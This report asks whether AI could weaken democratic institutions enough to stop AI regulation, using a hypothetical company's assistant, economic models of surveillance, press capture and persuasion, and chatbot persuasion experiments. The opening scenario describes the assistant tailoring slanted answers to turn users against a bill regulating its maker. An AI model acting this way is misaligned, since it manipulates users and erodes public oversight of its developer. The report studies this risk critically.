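# Could AI weaken democracy enough to prevent the regulation of AI?

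## How AI could weaken the politics that would restrain it

Governments restrain artificial intelligence (AI) the same way they restrain other industries. Legislatures pass laws, regulators enforce them, courts settle disputes, and journalists and protesters press these institutions to act. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, and other governments have written narrower rules or published voluntary guidance. Much of this applies to AI developers, the companies that build and sell advanced AI models.

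AI also affects the politics that produces such rules. People ask chatbots about candidates and bills, police forces use AI to watch crowds, and officials use it to handle claims and complaints. Some researchers fear a feedback loop in which these uses weaken democratic institutions until they can no longer regulate AI, and unregulated AI then weakens them further.

### The four links

The loop closes only if four things are true:

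1. AI makes persuasion, surveillance or control of information cheaper, or puts it in fewer hands.
2. This weakens a particular institution, such as an election, a legislature, a regulator, the press or protest.
3. The weakened institution constrains AI developers less than it otherwise would.
4. The less constrained developers then strengthen the first link, through their products or their money.

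In a hypothetical country, two thirds of adults get their news through an assistant made by one company, Halden. Parliament is debating a bill that would require Halden to let outsiders test each new model before release. When people ask the assistant about the bill, it starts with the drawbacks most relevant to them, telling a nurse about delays to medical software and a shopkeeper about higher prices. A political campaign would once have needed thousands of canvassers to do this (link 1). The newspapers that used to cover Halden have lost readers to the assistant, and two have closed their technology desks. Members of parliament receive anxious letters about the bill and see little reporting on the company, so parliament becomes worse at judging both (link 2). It passes the bill but makes the tests voluntary (link 3). Halden skips the tests and releases a model that remembers years of each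 user's conversations and uses them to argue more persuasively. It also spends some of the profit on the largest surviving newspaper (link 4), so the assistant is more persuasive and the press weaker when parliament debates the next bill.

Any of these steps could fail. Users might discount answers about Halden from its own product, or get different answers from a rival assistant. A scandal might get the bill passed anyway.

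The third and fourth links do not always hold. A government that no longer answers to its voters may still regulate AI companies harshly because it sees them as rivals for power, so proof that AI has damaged a democracy does not prove that AI developers have escaped control. The fourth link depends on which rule failed. If parliament had dropped a rule about instructions for making chemical weapons, Halden's assistant would not have become more persuasive, and only the money the company saved could have affected politics.

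Even in a closed loop, erosion can level off. Whether it does depends on the loop gain, which is how much new erosion one unit of erosion causes after one full turn. If each turn causes half as much erosion as the turn before, the total approaches twice the original amount. If each turn causes more erosion than the last, only something outside the loop can stop it.

### What there is to weaken

This report uses the term "democratic capacity" for what the loop is supposed to damage, because "democracy" is too broad. Democratic capacity is a society's ability to form judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, March 2026) calls this collective self-determination. The social half of democratic capacity is citizens' ability to form, contest and revise their beliefs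 without systematic distortion, and the political half is institutions' ability to register those beliefs, turn them into decisions and answer for the results. AI can damage either half or the connection between them. In Halden's country, the assistant's slanted answers damage the social half, and the loss of reporting leaves parliament less able to do its part in the political half.

Democratic backsliding is a narrower term for the gradual weakening of elections, rights and checks on power, usually by an elected government and often through steps that are individually legal. Democratic capacity can fall without backsliding, as it does in the Halden story, where elections stay free and ministers break no law.

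Entrenchment is a change that makes those in power, or the rules they favour, harder to remove later. If Halden's allies used a temporary majority to pass a law requiring a two-thirds vote of parliament to tighten AI rules, those rules would stay hard to tighten even after the allies lost their majority.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or lawmaker serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, as might happen if Halden's testers hoped for jobs there. Media capture occurs when a government or private interest controls news outlets that should be scrutinising it, and Halden's purchase of the newspaper is a clear example. Both are much older than AI and occur in otherwise healthy democracies.

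### Where the idea comes from

The economist Daron Acemoglu set out an early version of this argument in *Harms of AI* (2021). Governments often wait to see what harm a technology does and regulate afterwards. Acemoglu argued that this becomes harder if one of the harms is to democratic scrutiny, because the public and its representatives are then less able to impose regulation. He made the argument in equations as well as words and used it to argue for regulating early. He was clear that the argument was theoretical, and the paper did not measure whether this was happening.

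*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from regulation to the whole of society. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people for labour, taxes and willing cooperation. If AI replaces human labour, that dependence ends, and people's open control weakens too. Its example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue, needs little tax from its citizens and tends to be less accountable to them.

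The state can regulate the market, and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence passes between these systems as readily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. They add that solving a problem in one system can create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI profits to support people whom AI has put out of work, the economic problem eases, but the government no longer needs those people's taxes, and they now depend on it for their income. All this can happen without a conspiracy, because companies that build AI have an ordinary commercial reason to oppose some regulation, and success brings them more money to oppose the next rule.

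The full version of this argument depends on AI displacing human work on a very large scale, but the four-link loop requires much less displacement. Parliament in Halden's country could weaken its bill even if the only people who lost their jobs were a few technology reporters.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, concentrated on information. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for a non-profit that advises people on their careers, Hadshar described three processes that could leave a handful of people in charge: power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference". The last is the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. It could come about in four ways:

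- Companies and governments keep their AI work secret.
- Change moves too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow.
- AI advisers favour the companies that built them.
- Those with superior AI run campaigns to persuade or manipulate, down to a tailored effort aimed at each member of a legislature.

Hadshar called epistemic interference the least studied of the three processes and found surprisingly little work on how it would happen in practice. According to the profile, people's defences against persuasion may already be good, and epistemic interference alone would probably not produce extreme concentration of power.

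Hadshar made a stronger version of this argument in a short note of April 2026, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. Epistemic interventions are anything that helps people reason and stay informed. Hadshar argued that control of information has played a large part in past backsliding and coups, and that if everyone understood their own interests, a leader who meant to dismantle democracy would struggle to win a majority in a referendum or the legislature. Hadshar allowed for exceptions, including one that is important here, which is that an executive could still collude with powerful private companies against the public. Hadshar also suggested that good information habits may reinforce themselves, just as bad ones do. Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately gave only the favourable side, so it should be read as a hypothesis rather than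 a finding.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues brought the argument to the field of AI safety, which has mostly studied the behaviour of individual models. They point out that making a model safe requires institutions that decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. If AI damages those institutions, society loses the means to deal with more advanced systems. They also say that easily produced text and opaque decisions are enough to start the failures they describe, even if AI does not automate all human work.

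They consider the view that societies adapt to new technologies without help, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that AI may leave only years for an adjustment that used to take decades and, following Acemoglu, that AI may erode the capacity to adapt. The second point assumes that the feedback loop is already operating, so it can't serve as evidence that the loop exists, though it does show that the hopeful view could be wrong.

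A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration*, raises a harder problem for the loop. It uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Each can convert into the others, but they are often surprisingly independent. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become rich or famous. The loop depends on these conversions working well, because a developer has to turn wealth into political protection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI is unusual because it could reduce ordinary citizens' leverage in all four at once, leaving them no unaffected source of power with which to push back. That is an empirical claim, which the theory can't settle.

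### Who does the weakening

Three different agents could drive the loop, and evidence that would settle the matter for one may be useless for another.

The first is a government that uses AI on its own citizens or officials. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) warns that this can happen gradually in a working democracy, as agencies start using a system for purposes other than the one they bought it for. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) considers a stylised case in which an executive wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to act legally. If software checks the agency's decisions against standard criteria, insiders can test it repeatedly to learn which decisions pass. Good records may then offer no protection, because every recorded decision meets the criteria. Researchers can look for such abuse in purchasing contracts, in differences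 in enforcement against government and opposition supporters, and in changes in protest after a surveillance system is introduced. This evidence will mostly concern the first two links. To establish the third, researchers would have to show that the same government also went easy on AI developers, perhaps because it had come to rely on their products.

An AI company can weaken democracy with its wealth or with its product. *The Last Vote* (2025) argues that the capital and data advanced AI requires will concentrate power in a few firms, which can then capture democratic institutions by influencing regulators and making public bodies dependent on their technology. Kulveit and colleagues list lobbying, campaign donations and the purchase of media outlets as familiar ways to seek influence with money, and note that companies with heavy investments in advanced AI already own most of the largest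 social media sites. Such spending tends to appear in lobbying registers, donation records and share registers, though these records do not prove that it changed a vote.

Influence through the assistant itself is harder to study. Researchers have to ask the assistant about its maker's interests, compare its answers with those of rival assistants, and then test whether the answers change anyone's mind. Even a clear slant wouldn't show whether the company intended it. As 80,000 Hours observes, an AI adviser might favour its maker because the company trained it to, or because no one thought carefully about how training might skew it. Intent would matter to a court, but the slant would have the same effect on the politics of AI regulation either way.

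AI use could also weaken democracy without anyone directing it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how automated welfare administration might decay. Citizens can't see how the system reaches its decisions, and some complain. Officials under pressure to look efficient and legitimate treat the complaints as attacks on their authority and unite against them. Citizens then give up or resist in scattered ways, which removes the criticism that might have corrected the system. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add cases in which each individual use is harmless, such as a flood of polite, well-argued submissions to an agency, or millions of people drafting their opinions with similar models until the range of arguments in public life narrows.

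No one plans this kind of erosion, so no leaked memo will prove it. Researchers have to compare places or periods with more and less AI, then rule out other causes, including declines in trust and in newspapers that began before chatbots existed. The evidence is likely to stay weaker than for the other two agents, but that is no reason to think the effect is smaller. The remedies also differ. A ban on deceptive political advertising might restrain a party or a company, but it would not affect diffuse erosion.

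### Slowed, distorted or disabled

Claims that AI could "prevent" its own regulation conflate three outcomes. Regulation is slowed when a rule arrives later than it otherwise would have. It is distorted when a rule favours those it should constrain, like the voluntary tests in Halden's country. It is disabled when a majority wants a rule for several electoral cycles but has no effective way to get it.

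That last test requires a majority to want the rule, since a legislature that declines to pass an unpopular one is doing its job. The majority has to want it through several elections, since popular measures often fail for years in healthy democracies, usually because voters care more about something else. It must also be impossible to get the rule through the national legislature, the courts, regional governments, regulators acting under existing law, a referendum where the constitution allows one, or a change of government. If any of these routes is still open, regulation is at worst slow and indirect.

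Democratic institutions can restrain AI only if they still work. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes all exist on paper but no longer have much effect. Someone who read the constitution in that future would find nothing wrong. A better test of each of these means is whether people have recently used it to impose a costly rule on a comparably rich industry that opposed the rule.

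The test can miss the effects of the first link. If AI persuaded most people that they did not want regulation, there would be no frustrated majority, and the test would show no problem. A poll can't distinguish people who have weighed the question from people who have heard only one side. The test therefore covers only the political half of democratic capacity. Assessing the social half requires separate evidence about what people hear and whether they can still change their minds.

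Scholars also disagree about whether democracies restrained economic power before AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that they never held it to account, that this is how the modern democratic state normally works, and that expecting such states to check large technology companies is "simply delusional". If so, there is little restraint left for AI to weaken. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept part of this premise. They write that public institutions have long favoured organised and wealthy groups, and that AI would intensify this existing inequality. The history of tobacco is evidence against the stronger claim that democracies never hold economic power to account. The industry delayed regulation for decades and shaped much of what was eventually passed, but many democracies still adopted advertising bans, heavy taxes and smoke-free workplaces. By the definitions above, the industry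 slowed and distorted regulation but did not prevent it.

Tobacco companies, however, sold much the same product throughout those decades, while AI developers replace theirs every few months. Three electoral cycles last twelve years or more in most countries, so by the time a society learned that regulation had been disabled, the products responsible would have long been in use. A delay of a single parliament counts only as slowing regulation, but it might give Halden time to release the model used to win the next debate.

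## Formal models of how a weakened democracy stays weak

Economists have modelled several links of the loop, in some cases more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Their models make the assumptions explicit, so someone who doubts the conclusion can see which assumption to dispute, but they can't establish that the loop is operating anywhere.

### Loop gain

Imagine a country that loses some democratic capacity for reasons outside the loop, such as local newspapers closing because advertisers have moved online. Without the loop, erosion would stay at this background level, s. The loop adds further erosion in proportion to the erosion that already exists, and that proportion is the loop gain, g:

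erosion next period = s + g × erosion now

If g is below 1, erosion settles at s/(1 − g), and if g is above 1, it keeps growing.

The gain, g, is the product of the strengths of the links. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in Halden's country one unit of erosion removes 0.5 units of constraint on the company. Each unit of lost constraint gives Halden 0.6 units of extra political influence, and each unit of influence causes 0.4 units of new erosion. Then g is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12, and erosion settles at about 1.14s, so the loop makes the original problem only about 14% worse. If g were 0.9, erosion would settle at 10s.

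A runaway loop is harder to get than it sounds because the strengths of its links multiply. Three equally strong links would each need a strength of about 0.97 to produce a gain of 0.9, so almost nothing could be lost at any step. But erosion can happen through several routes at once, and their gains add. If Halden's money contributes 0.12, its assistant's answers 0.3 and government surveillance 0.2, the total gain is 0.62, and erosion settles at about 2.6s.

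It would be difficult to tell a dangerous loop from a merely bad one in time. Starting from a background erosion of 1, a gain of 0.9 produces 1, 1.9 and 2.7 in the first three periods, while a gain of 1.1 produces 1, 2.1 and 3.3. With noisy data, the two loops would look the same. By the tenth period they reach 6.5 and 15.9, but if a period is an electoral cycle, that is about 40 years away. The gain can also change. Public alarm might lower it, and the loss of the last reporters who cover technology might raise it.

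### Thresholds

A gain below 1 is safe only if the damage can be undone. Suppose background erosion is 1 and the gain is 0.5, so that erosion rises through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2. Suppose also that once erosion passes 1.8, Halden's allies can win a temporary majority and pass weak AI rules that only a two-thirds vote can change. They can first do this in the fourth period, when erosion reaches 1.875.

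If the background erosion then stopped, the remaining erosion would halve every period and soon almost vanish. The press would recover and voters would be well informed again, but they would still need two thirds of parliament. If the courts, regional governments and existing regulators offered no way around the law, the country would be unable to regulate AI even though its democracy was otherwise healthy.

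With a gain of 0.4 instead of 0.5, erosion would have settled at about 1.67 and the allies would never have had enough votes. So the distance to the nearest irreversible step can matter more than whether the gain exceeds 1. An outside shock, such as a war or a financial crisis, could also push a country over the threshold when the loop alone would not.

### Surveillance and protest

In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu modelled how surveillance affects protest. An elite chooses a policy, and citizens can overturn it only by protesting. They gain more from protesting when the policy is further from what they want, but protesting also has personal downsides, which are small for some people and large for others. The state can identify a limited number of protesters and punishes those it identifies. The elite knows all this when it chooses the policy.

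A worked example shows how strongly a little surveillance can affect policy. Let 0 be the policy citizens want and 1 the policy the elite wants. If the elite sets policy p, a citizen's benefit from protesting is also p, and the punishment for being caught is 1. Citizens' personal costs of protesting are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a protest succeeds equals the share of citizens who join it, and a successful protest resets policy to 0. The elite wants the expected policy to be as close to 1 as possible.

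Without surveillance, everyone whose cost is below p protests, so the share protesting is p and the elite keeps its policy with probability 1 − p. Expected policy is p(1 − p). The elite does best at p = 0.5, where half the population protests and expected policy is 0.25.

Now let the state identify a share d of the population, which is its detection capacity. If a share q protests, each protester is caught with probability d/q, so people are safer in a large crowd. A citizen joins only if their personal cost is below p − d/q. Turnout is therefore stable only where

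q = p − d/q, or q² − pq + d = 0

This equation has a solution only if p is at least 2√d. If p is lower, then whatever turnout people expect, fewer than that find it worth going, so turnout falls to zero.

When d is 0.04, the cut-off is 0.4. The elite can set policy just under 0.4 and keep it with certainty. If it tried to set it at 0.5, 40% of citizens would protest and expected policy would be only 0.3.

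| Detection capacity | Policy the elite chooses | Share protesting | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | just under 0.40 | none | about 0.40 |
| 0.09 | just under 0.60 | none | about 0.60 |
| 0.16 | just under 0.80 | none | about 0.80 |

(The derivative and first-order condition printed in the August 2021 version of Acemoglu's paper appear to contain slips, so it is safer to work from the payoffs, as here.)

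In one model, a state that can identify only 4% of the population stops a protest that half the population would have joined. The elite also chooses a milder policy than it would without surveillance, 0.40 instead of 0.50. Citizens are still worse off, because they can no longer overturn the elite's decisions. An outside observer might think they were content, because the government is more moderate and there is no protest.

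The change is also sudden. When detection capacity is below about 0.018, the elite still prefers an ambitious policy and tolerates the protests. Just above that level, it switches to the policy that nobody protests against, and protest turnout falls from nearly half the population to zero. A government that adds cameras gradually might see little effect for years and then a large effect all at once.

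These figures are based on the best case for turnout, in which citizens always manage the largest turnout that can sustain itself. But with any surveillance, zero turnout also sustains itself, because a lone protester would certainly be caught. If everyone expected everyone else to stay at home, the elite could set policy at 1 with hardly any cameras. A government might therefore gain more by disrupting the messages people use to organise than by identifying more faces.

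The result depends on AI improving the state's surveillance without improving citizens' ability to resist. If AI also helped citizens see how a policy harmed them, and this doubled their benefit from protesting, expected policy would fall from about 0.80 to 0.40 at a detection capacity of 0.16. Institutions outside the elite's control can also lower expected policy. If judges threw out half the cases against protesters, it would fall to about 0.57.

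Data on facial recognition and unrest can test whether surveillance deters protest, but not whether the same government is then lenient with AI developers, which the loop also requires. Few people protest about how AI models are tested, so in most democracies this formal model applies less directly to AI rules than to the general freedom to object.

### Automation and the need for cooperation

In Acemoglu's paper, citizens also have leverage without protest marches, because governments and employers need people to work willingly. If an elite takes away citizens' political say, citizens can strike, leave or put in less effort, which lowers output. Fear of this gives the elite a reason to respect democracy even when it could get away with ignoring it.

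Automation weakens that reason. In a common model of production, output depends on capital and labour, each raised to an exponent that measures its importance. Labour's exponent falls as machines take over tasks. Suppose lost cooperation halves the productivity of labour. Output then falls by 38% if labour's exponent is 0.7 (0.5^0.7 ≈ 0.62), but by only 7% if the exponent is 0.1.

Suppose also that democracy costs the elite the equivalent of 20% of output in taxes and higher wages, and that the elite would bear any loss of output itself. The elite then does better by keeping democracy if the exponent is 0.7, and by abandoning it if the exponent is 0.1. Its preference switches at about 0.32. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument with their example of the rentier state, but the equation shows how far automation would have to go before the elite gained by abandoning democracy. Labour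 still earns more than half of national income in most rich countries, so on these numbers that point is some way off.

The key assumption is that machines can replace uncooperative people fairly easily. That may be wrong even in a highly automated economy. If all other work depended on the tasks still done by humans, such as repairing power stations, halving workers' productivity could halve output, however small their share of the work. Citizens would also keep some leverage if the elite still needed human soldiers and police. If citizens owned much of the AI capital, the elite would need their cooperation as owners, though citizens might then have less interest in regulating the industry.

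Acemoglu offered a separate argument for why AI would keep getting better at the uses that weaken citizens, which neither of these models explains. Companies and governments can pay far more for AI than ordinary people can, so if they want tools for monitoring and automation, researchers will build those instead of tools that protect privacy or help citizens organise. Unregulated innovation is then unlikely to correct itself. This argument supports the fourth link and would raise the loop gain, because each round of weak regulation would leave the elite with better tools for the next. It also implies that public funding could change the direction of research.

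### Elites that lose formal power

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson set out to explain why some societies become more democratic but their economies then change little. They distinguished formal power, which comes from institutions such as the vote, from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or force. An elite that loses formal power has a reason to gain more de facto power through lobbying, bribery, control of political parties or violence.

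In one model, an elite and the citizens compete in every period. Each side's strength depends partly on what its members spend. Citizens also get a random amount of strength, which reflects how well they happen to organise, and a fixed advantage if the country is a democracy. The stronger side chooses economic policy and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

Citizens in this model spend nothing on lobbying. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers €200 million each and benefit 50 million citizens by €40 each. A developer will hire lobbyists to protect €200 million, but no citizen will do so for €40, even though the citizens' total gain of €2 billion is twice the developers' total loss of €1 billion.

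The elite's spending can then cancel out the advantage that democracy gives citizens. Suppose the elite has ten members, each unit of spending buys one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens 20 extra units of power. Each member of the elite spends 2 units more under democracy than under dictatorship, and the elite wins equally often under both. This happens because the elite keeps spending until one more unit of power is no longer worth its price. Neither that price nor what the elite gains by winning depends on the current form of government, so the elite stops at the same chance of winning in both. Acemoglu and Robinson call this invariance.

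Exact invariance, in which the elite offsets everything it loses to democracy, is a special case. It requires money to be as effective in a democracy as in a dictatorship, the cost of influence to rise in a straight line with the amount bought, and democracy to add a fixed amount to citizens' strength. If money buys less influence in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of its loss. Limits on donations therefore matter more than they might seem to, because they can allow democracy to change outcomes that it would otherwise leave the same.

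Strengthening democracy a little can backfire. A larger advantage for citizens gives the elite more to lose under democracy, so the elite spends more to avoid it. In the invariant case, it spends enough more that it wins more often. If the advantage becomes large enough, however, the elite can stop spending and democracy can become permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson found that the bad outcome may still remain possible alongside the good one, and which of them occurs can depend on what people expect.

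If it is harder to overthrow a democracy than to influence its policies, the model produces "captured democracy", in which elections continue for a long time but economic policy usually favours the elite. Under some conditions, policy favours the elite more often than it would in a dictatorship, because the elite spends so heavily in the hope of ending democracy that it wins most policy contests in the meantime. This stronger result depends on the particular mathematical form the model uses for the citizens' random strength.

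Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, enslaved people gained freedom and the vote, but landowners used disenfranchisement, intimidation and lynching to keep a system of low-wage plantation labour. Effective reform took almost another century. They contrast this with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and also abolished trading monopolies. This reduced both the elite's power to control politics and what they could gain from doing so.

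An elite in this model is more dominant when it has fewer members, more to gain and more patience. The AI industry worryingly resembles such an elite, with a handful of leading companies and investors who are paying for profits many years away. A law that broke up Halden's control of the news would reduce what Halden could gain from politics, and might protect later AI rules more than a new right for citizens to comment on them would.

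But the elite in the model also has a single set of interests, whereas real AI developers compete with one another, and publishers, insurers or film studios may want stricter rules than any developer does. If rival elites spend on opposite sides, much of their spending cancels out, and citizens' votes count for more.

AI could also help citizens, but better tools alone would probably not be enough. The model's result holds only if citizens sufficiently outnumber the elite, and the number required rises in proportion to the effectiveness of citizens' spending relative to the elite's. A tool that made citizens' spending ten times as effective would multiply that number by ten, which still might make no difference in a country of 50 million people with five AI developers. Citizens usually overcome the problem of acting alone by joining unions, parties and campaign groups that collect money from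 all of them, but the model has no such organisations. Its citizens have only the random bursts of strength, such as might follow a scandal, and surveillance of the kind Acemoglu modelled would weaken those.

### The price of silencing the press

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, modelled when a government can keep citizens from learning about its wrongdoing by paying the press to keep quiet. In their model, every news outlet has proof of the wrongdoing, and the government offers each one a payment for silence. An outlet that publishes earns money from its audience, but shares that audience with every other outlet that publishes.

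Suppose the whole audience is worth 10. If ten outlets publish the story, each earns 1. But if nine have agreed to stay quiet, the tenth can publish alone and earn the full 10. The government must therefore offer each outlet 10, not 1, so silencing ten outlets costs 100 and silencing two costs 20. If staying in office is worth 50 to the government, it will capture a press with two outlets but not one with ten.

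The price of a news outlet's silence also depends on how easily the government can reward it. A state broadcaster is easy to reward, and so is a private owner whose other businesses depend on government decisions. Besley and Prat give the example of the carmaker Fiat, whose group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers until 2003 and could benefit from restrictions on Asian car imports. Silvio Berlusconi owned television channels while he was Italy's prime minister, so he had no need to pay for their silence. A newspaper with many small shareholders and no other business is much harder to reward.

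Besley and Prat compared these predictions with data from 88 countries. Where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the five largest newspapers held more than 75% of the market, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3. They warn that these comparisons don't show cause and effect. A long-serving leader has also had more time to take over newspapers.

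AI could make the press cheaper to capture even if no newspaper closed. To silence an outlet, a government would have to pay it as much as the audience for the story is worth to it. If readers moved to chatbots and that value fell from 10 to 4, silencing all ten outlets would cost 40 instead of 100. A government that valued staying in office at 50 would then be willing to pay.

The damage is greater if outlets are free to open and close, because a fall in audience revenue then leaves fewer outlets able to cover their costs and makes each remaining one cheaper to silence. AI may also make outlets cheaper to run, which would encourage new ones to open. But if audience revenue halved, running costs would have to fall by about three quarters to keep the press as hard to capture as before.

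New outlets would help only if they could uncover news themselves. In another version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. A few spend heavily, and the many others discover little. The government pays off only those that have the story, and a serious scandal stays hidden if the weaker outlets never find it. Websites that used AI to rewrite other people's news would therefore add almost no protection, however many there were.

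In Besley and Prat's model, many outlets are harder to silence than few because they compete for the same audience, so an outlet earns more from a story when the others stay silent. Besley and Prat also assume, for simplicity, that one honest outlet informs every voter, but they note that the main result does not need this. The result does need competition, which would be weaker if each person relied on one assistant. Suppose ten assistants each had a tenth of the audience, worth 1, and users never heard what the other assistants reported. An assistant that broke the silence would gain no users from the others, so the government could buy its silence for 1 instead of 10. It could silence all ten for 10, or leave a majority of users uninformed by silencing six for 6.

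The model also assumes that the outlet and the subject of the story are separate, so that the subject has to pay the outlet to suppress it. When people ask Halden's assistant about Halden, the company can suppress the story without paying anyone. A rival assistant has a strong commercial reason to report the story, but that protects Halden's users only if the news reaches them. News shared between users of different assistants, or a public broadcaster that most people still watch, would restore much of the protection that Besley and Prat found in having many outlets.

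### Cheaper persuasion

A government that can change people's minds has less need to hide the news from them. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models how an elite would shape public opinion if AI made it cheap to change, and finds that a single elite would often want the public to be evenly divided.

In each period of the model, an elite wants one of two policies and needs majority support to enact it. Its preference can change with circumstances. The elite can shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Kunievsky defines polarization as closeness to a 50–50 split in opinion, not as hostility between the two sides.

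Suppose the elite gains 1 whenever it gets the policy it wants, and changing the views of a share x of the public costs it 10x². This year it wants policy A, which 70% of people support, but there is an even chance that next year it will want policy B. If it does nothing now, switching to B would require changing the views of 20% of the public at a cost of 0.4, so the expected cost is 0.2. If it lowers support for A to about 63% now, it pays about 0.04 this year and cuts next year's expected cost to about 0.09. The elite therefore benefits from weakening a majority that agrees with it, because a later switch to B would cost less.

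If persuasion were four times as expensive, moving 20% of the public would cost 1.6, more than either policy is worth, so the elite would leave opinion at 70%. When Kunievsky extended the model to an unlimited number of periods, opinion never moved away from an even split, and cheaper persuasion brought it there faster.

Rivalry can reverse this when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. If the public is evenly divided, the next government can win a majority with almost no effort. The current government may therefore prefer to build a majority so large that its rival won't find it worth overturning. With the costs in the example, that requires about 82% support. Kunievsky calls the positions beyond this point "semi-lock" regions, where the government has made the public more united for its own purposes.

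This defence fails if persuasion becomes cheap enough. If the cost halves to 5x², a majority is safe only above about 95%. At 4x² or less, no majority is safe, because a rival could afford to win over half the population. Neither side can then keep its gains, and both return to keeping the public divided. Kunievsky found the same pattern by solving the longer game numerically. Rivals are therefore a restraint in this model only while persuasion remains expensive, whereas in the model of elite spending they would help citizens by cancelling out each other's money.

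The elite prefers an even split only if it is unsure what it will want later. This assumption fits a ruling party that faces unpredictable events, but not Halden, if Halden will always oppose mandatory testing. A company with a fixed aim would prefer a secure majority on its side. Kunievsky also found that the incentive to divide people weakens when the elite expects its current circumstances to last.

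Even so, a divided public might be enough for Halden. If persuasion keeps support for AI rules moving above and below 50%, no majority lasts long enough for regulation to count as disabled. The institutions would appear to work well, because the public would never make a clear demand that they then failed to carry out.

In this model, people don't become suspicious of messages that suit those in power, and only the ruling elite can persuade them, so the opposition can't respond until it takes office. If citizens used AI to check what they heard, or if the opposition could answer straight away, persuasion would be harder and the elite would attempt less of it.

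In the model, people's opinions also stay where the elite has moved them until someone pays to change them again. Preparing the public for a change of policy depends on this. If people returned to their old views within a few weeks, an elite could still buy a majority just before a vote, but it would have to pay again each time, and moving opinion a year in advance would waste money.

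## Experiments on whether chatbots change political views

Kunievsky's model depends on how much it costs to change people's opinions with AI and how long the changes last. Several large randomised trials now provide evidence on both. Chatbots instructed to persuade can shift people's views a long way in one conversation about a political issue, and part of the shift lasts for weeks. Slipping political arguments into conversations about other things has much less effect.

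### The usual survey experiment

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers pay people to fill in an online questionnaire that asks, for example, whether the minimum wage should rise. They then randomly assign some participants to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. The rest form a control group, who chat about an unrelated topic or don't chat at all. Everyone then answers the question again. Because the groups are assigned at random, any difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the conversation.

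Some studies report that difference in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Others divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's opinions differ, so readers can compare results from different scales. Suppose support for the testing bill in Halden's country averages 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. A chatbot that lowers the average to 45 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile, and a shift of 0.034 only to the 51st.

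Nearly all these experiments test overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly about the disputed issue. Stealth persuasion, in which the chatbot works its arguments into conversations about other things, is harder to study because researchers have to wait for the right conversations to happen.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges with the chatbot, but the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points out of 100. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every feature that increased persuasion would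 move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written.

Chatbots change people's views of candidates less than their views of policies, at least when voters already know the candidates well. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump.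 In Canada and Poland, with samples of about 1,500 and 2,100 according to Scientific American, the average shift was about ten points.

The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians who had talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose Carney than those who had talked to the opposing chatbot. The equivalent gap for Harris was 3.1 points.

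The same team also tested whether chatbots could change views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effects reached double digits, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Presumably few voters had settled opinions about psychedelics, and few have them about testing rules for AI models, so the Massachusetts result is probably a better guide to a debate over AI regulation than the result from the American presidential election.

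*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour such as signing petitions, which takes more commitment than giving an opinion in a survey, and also found sizeable effects.

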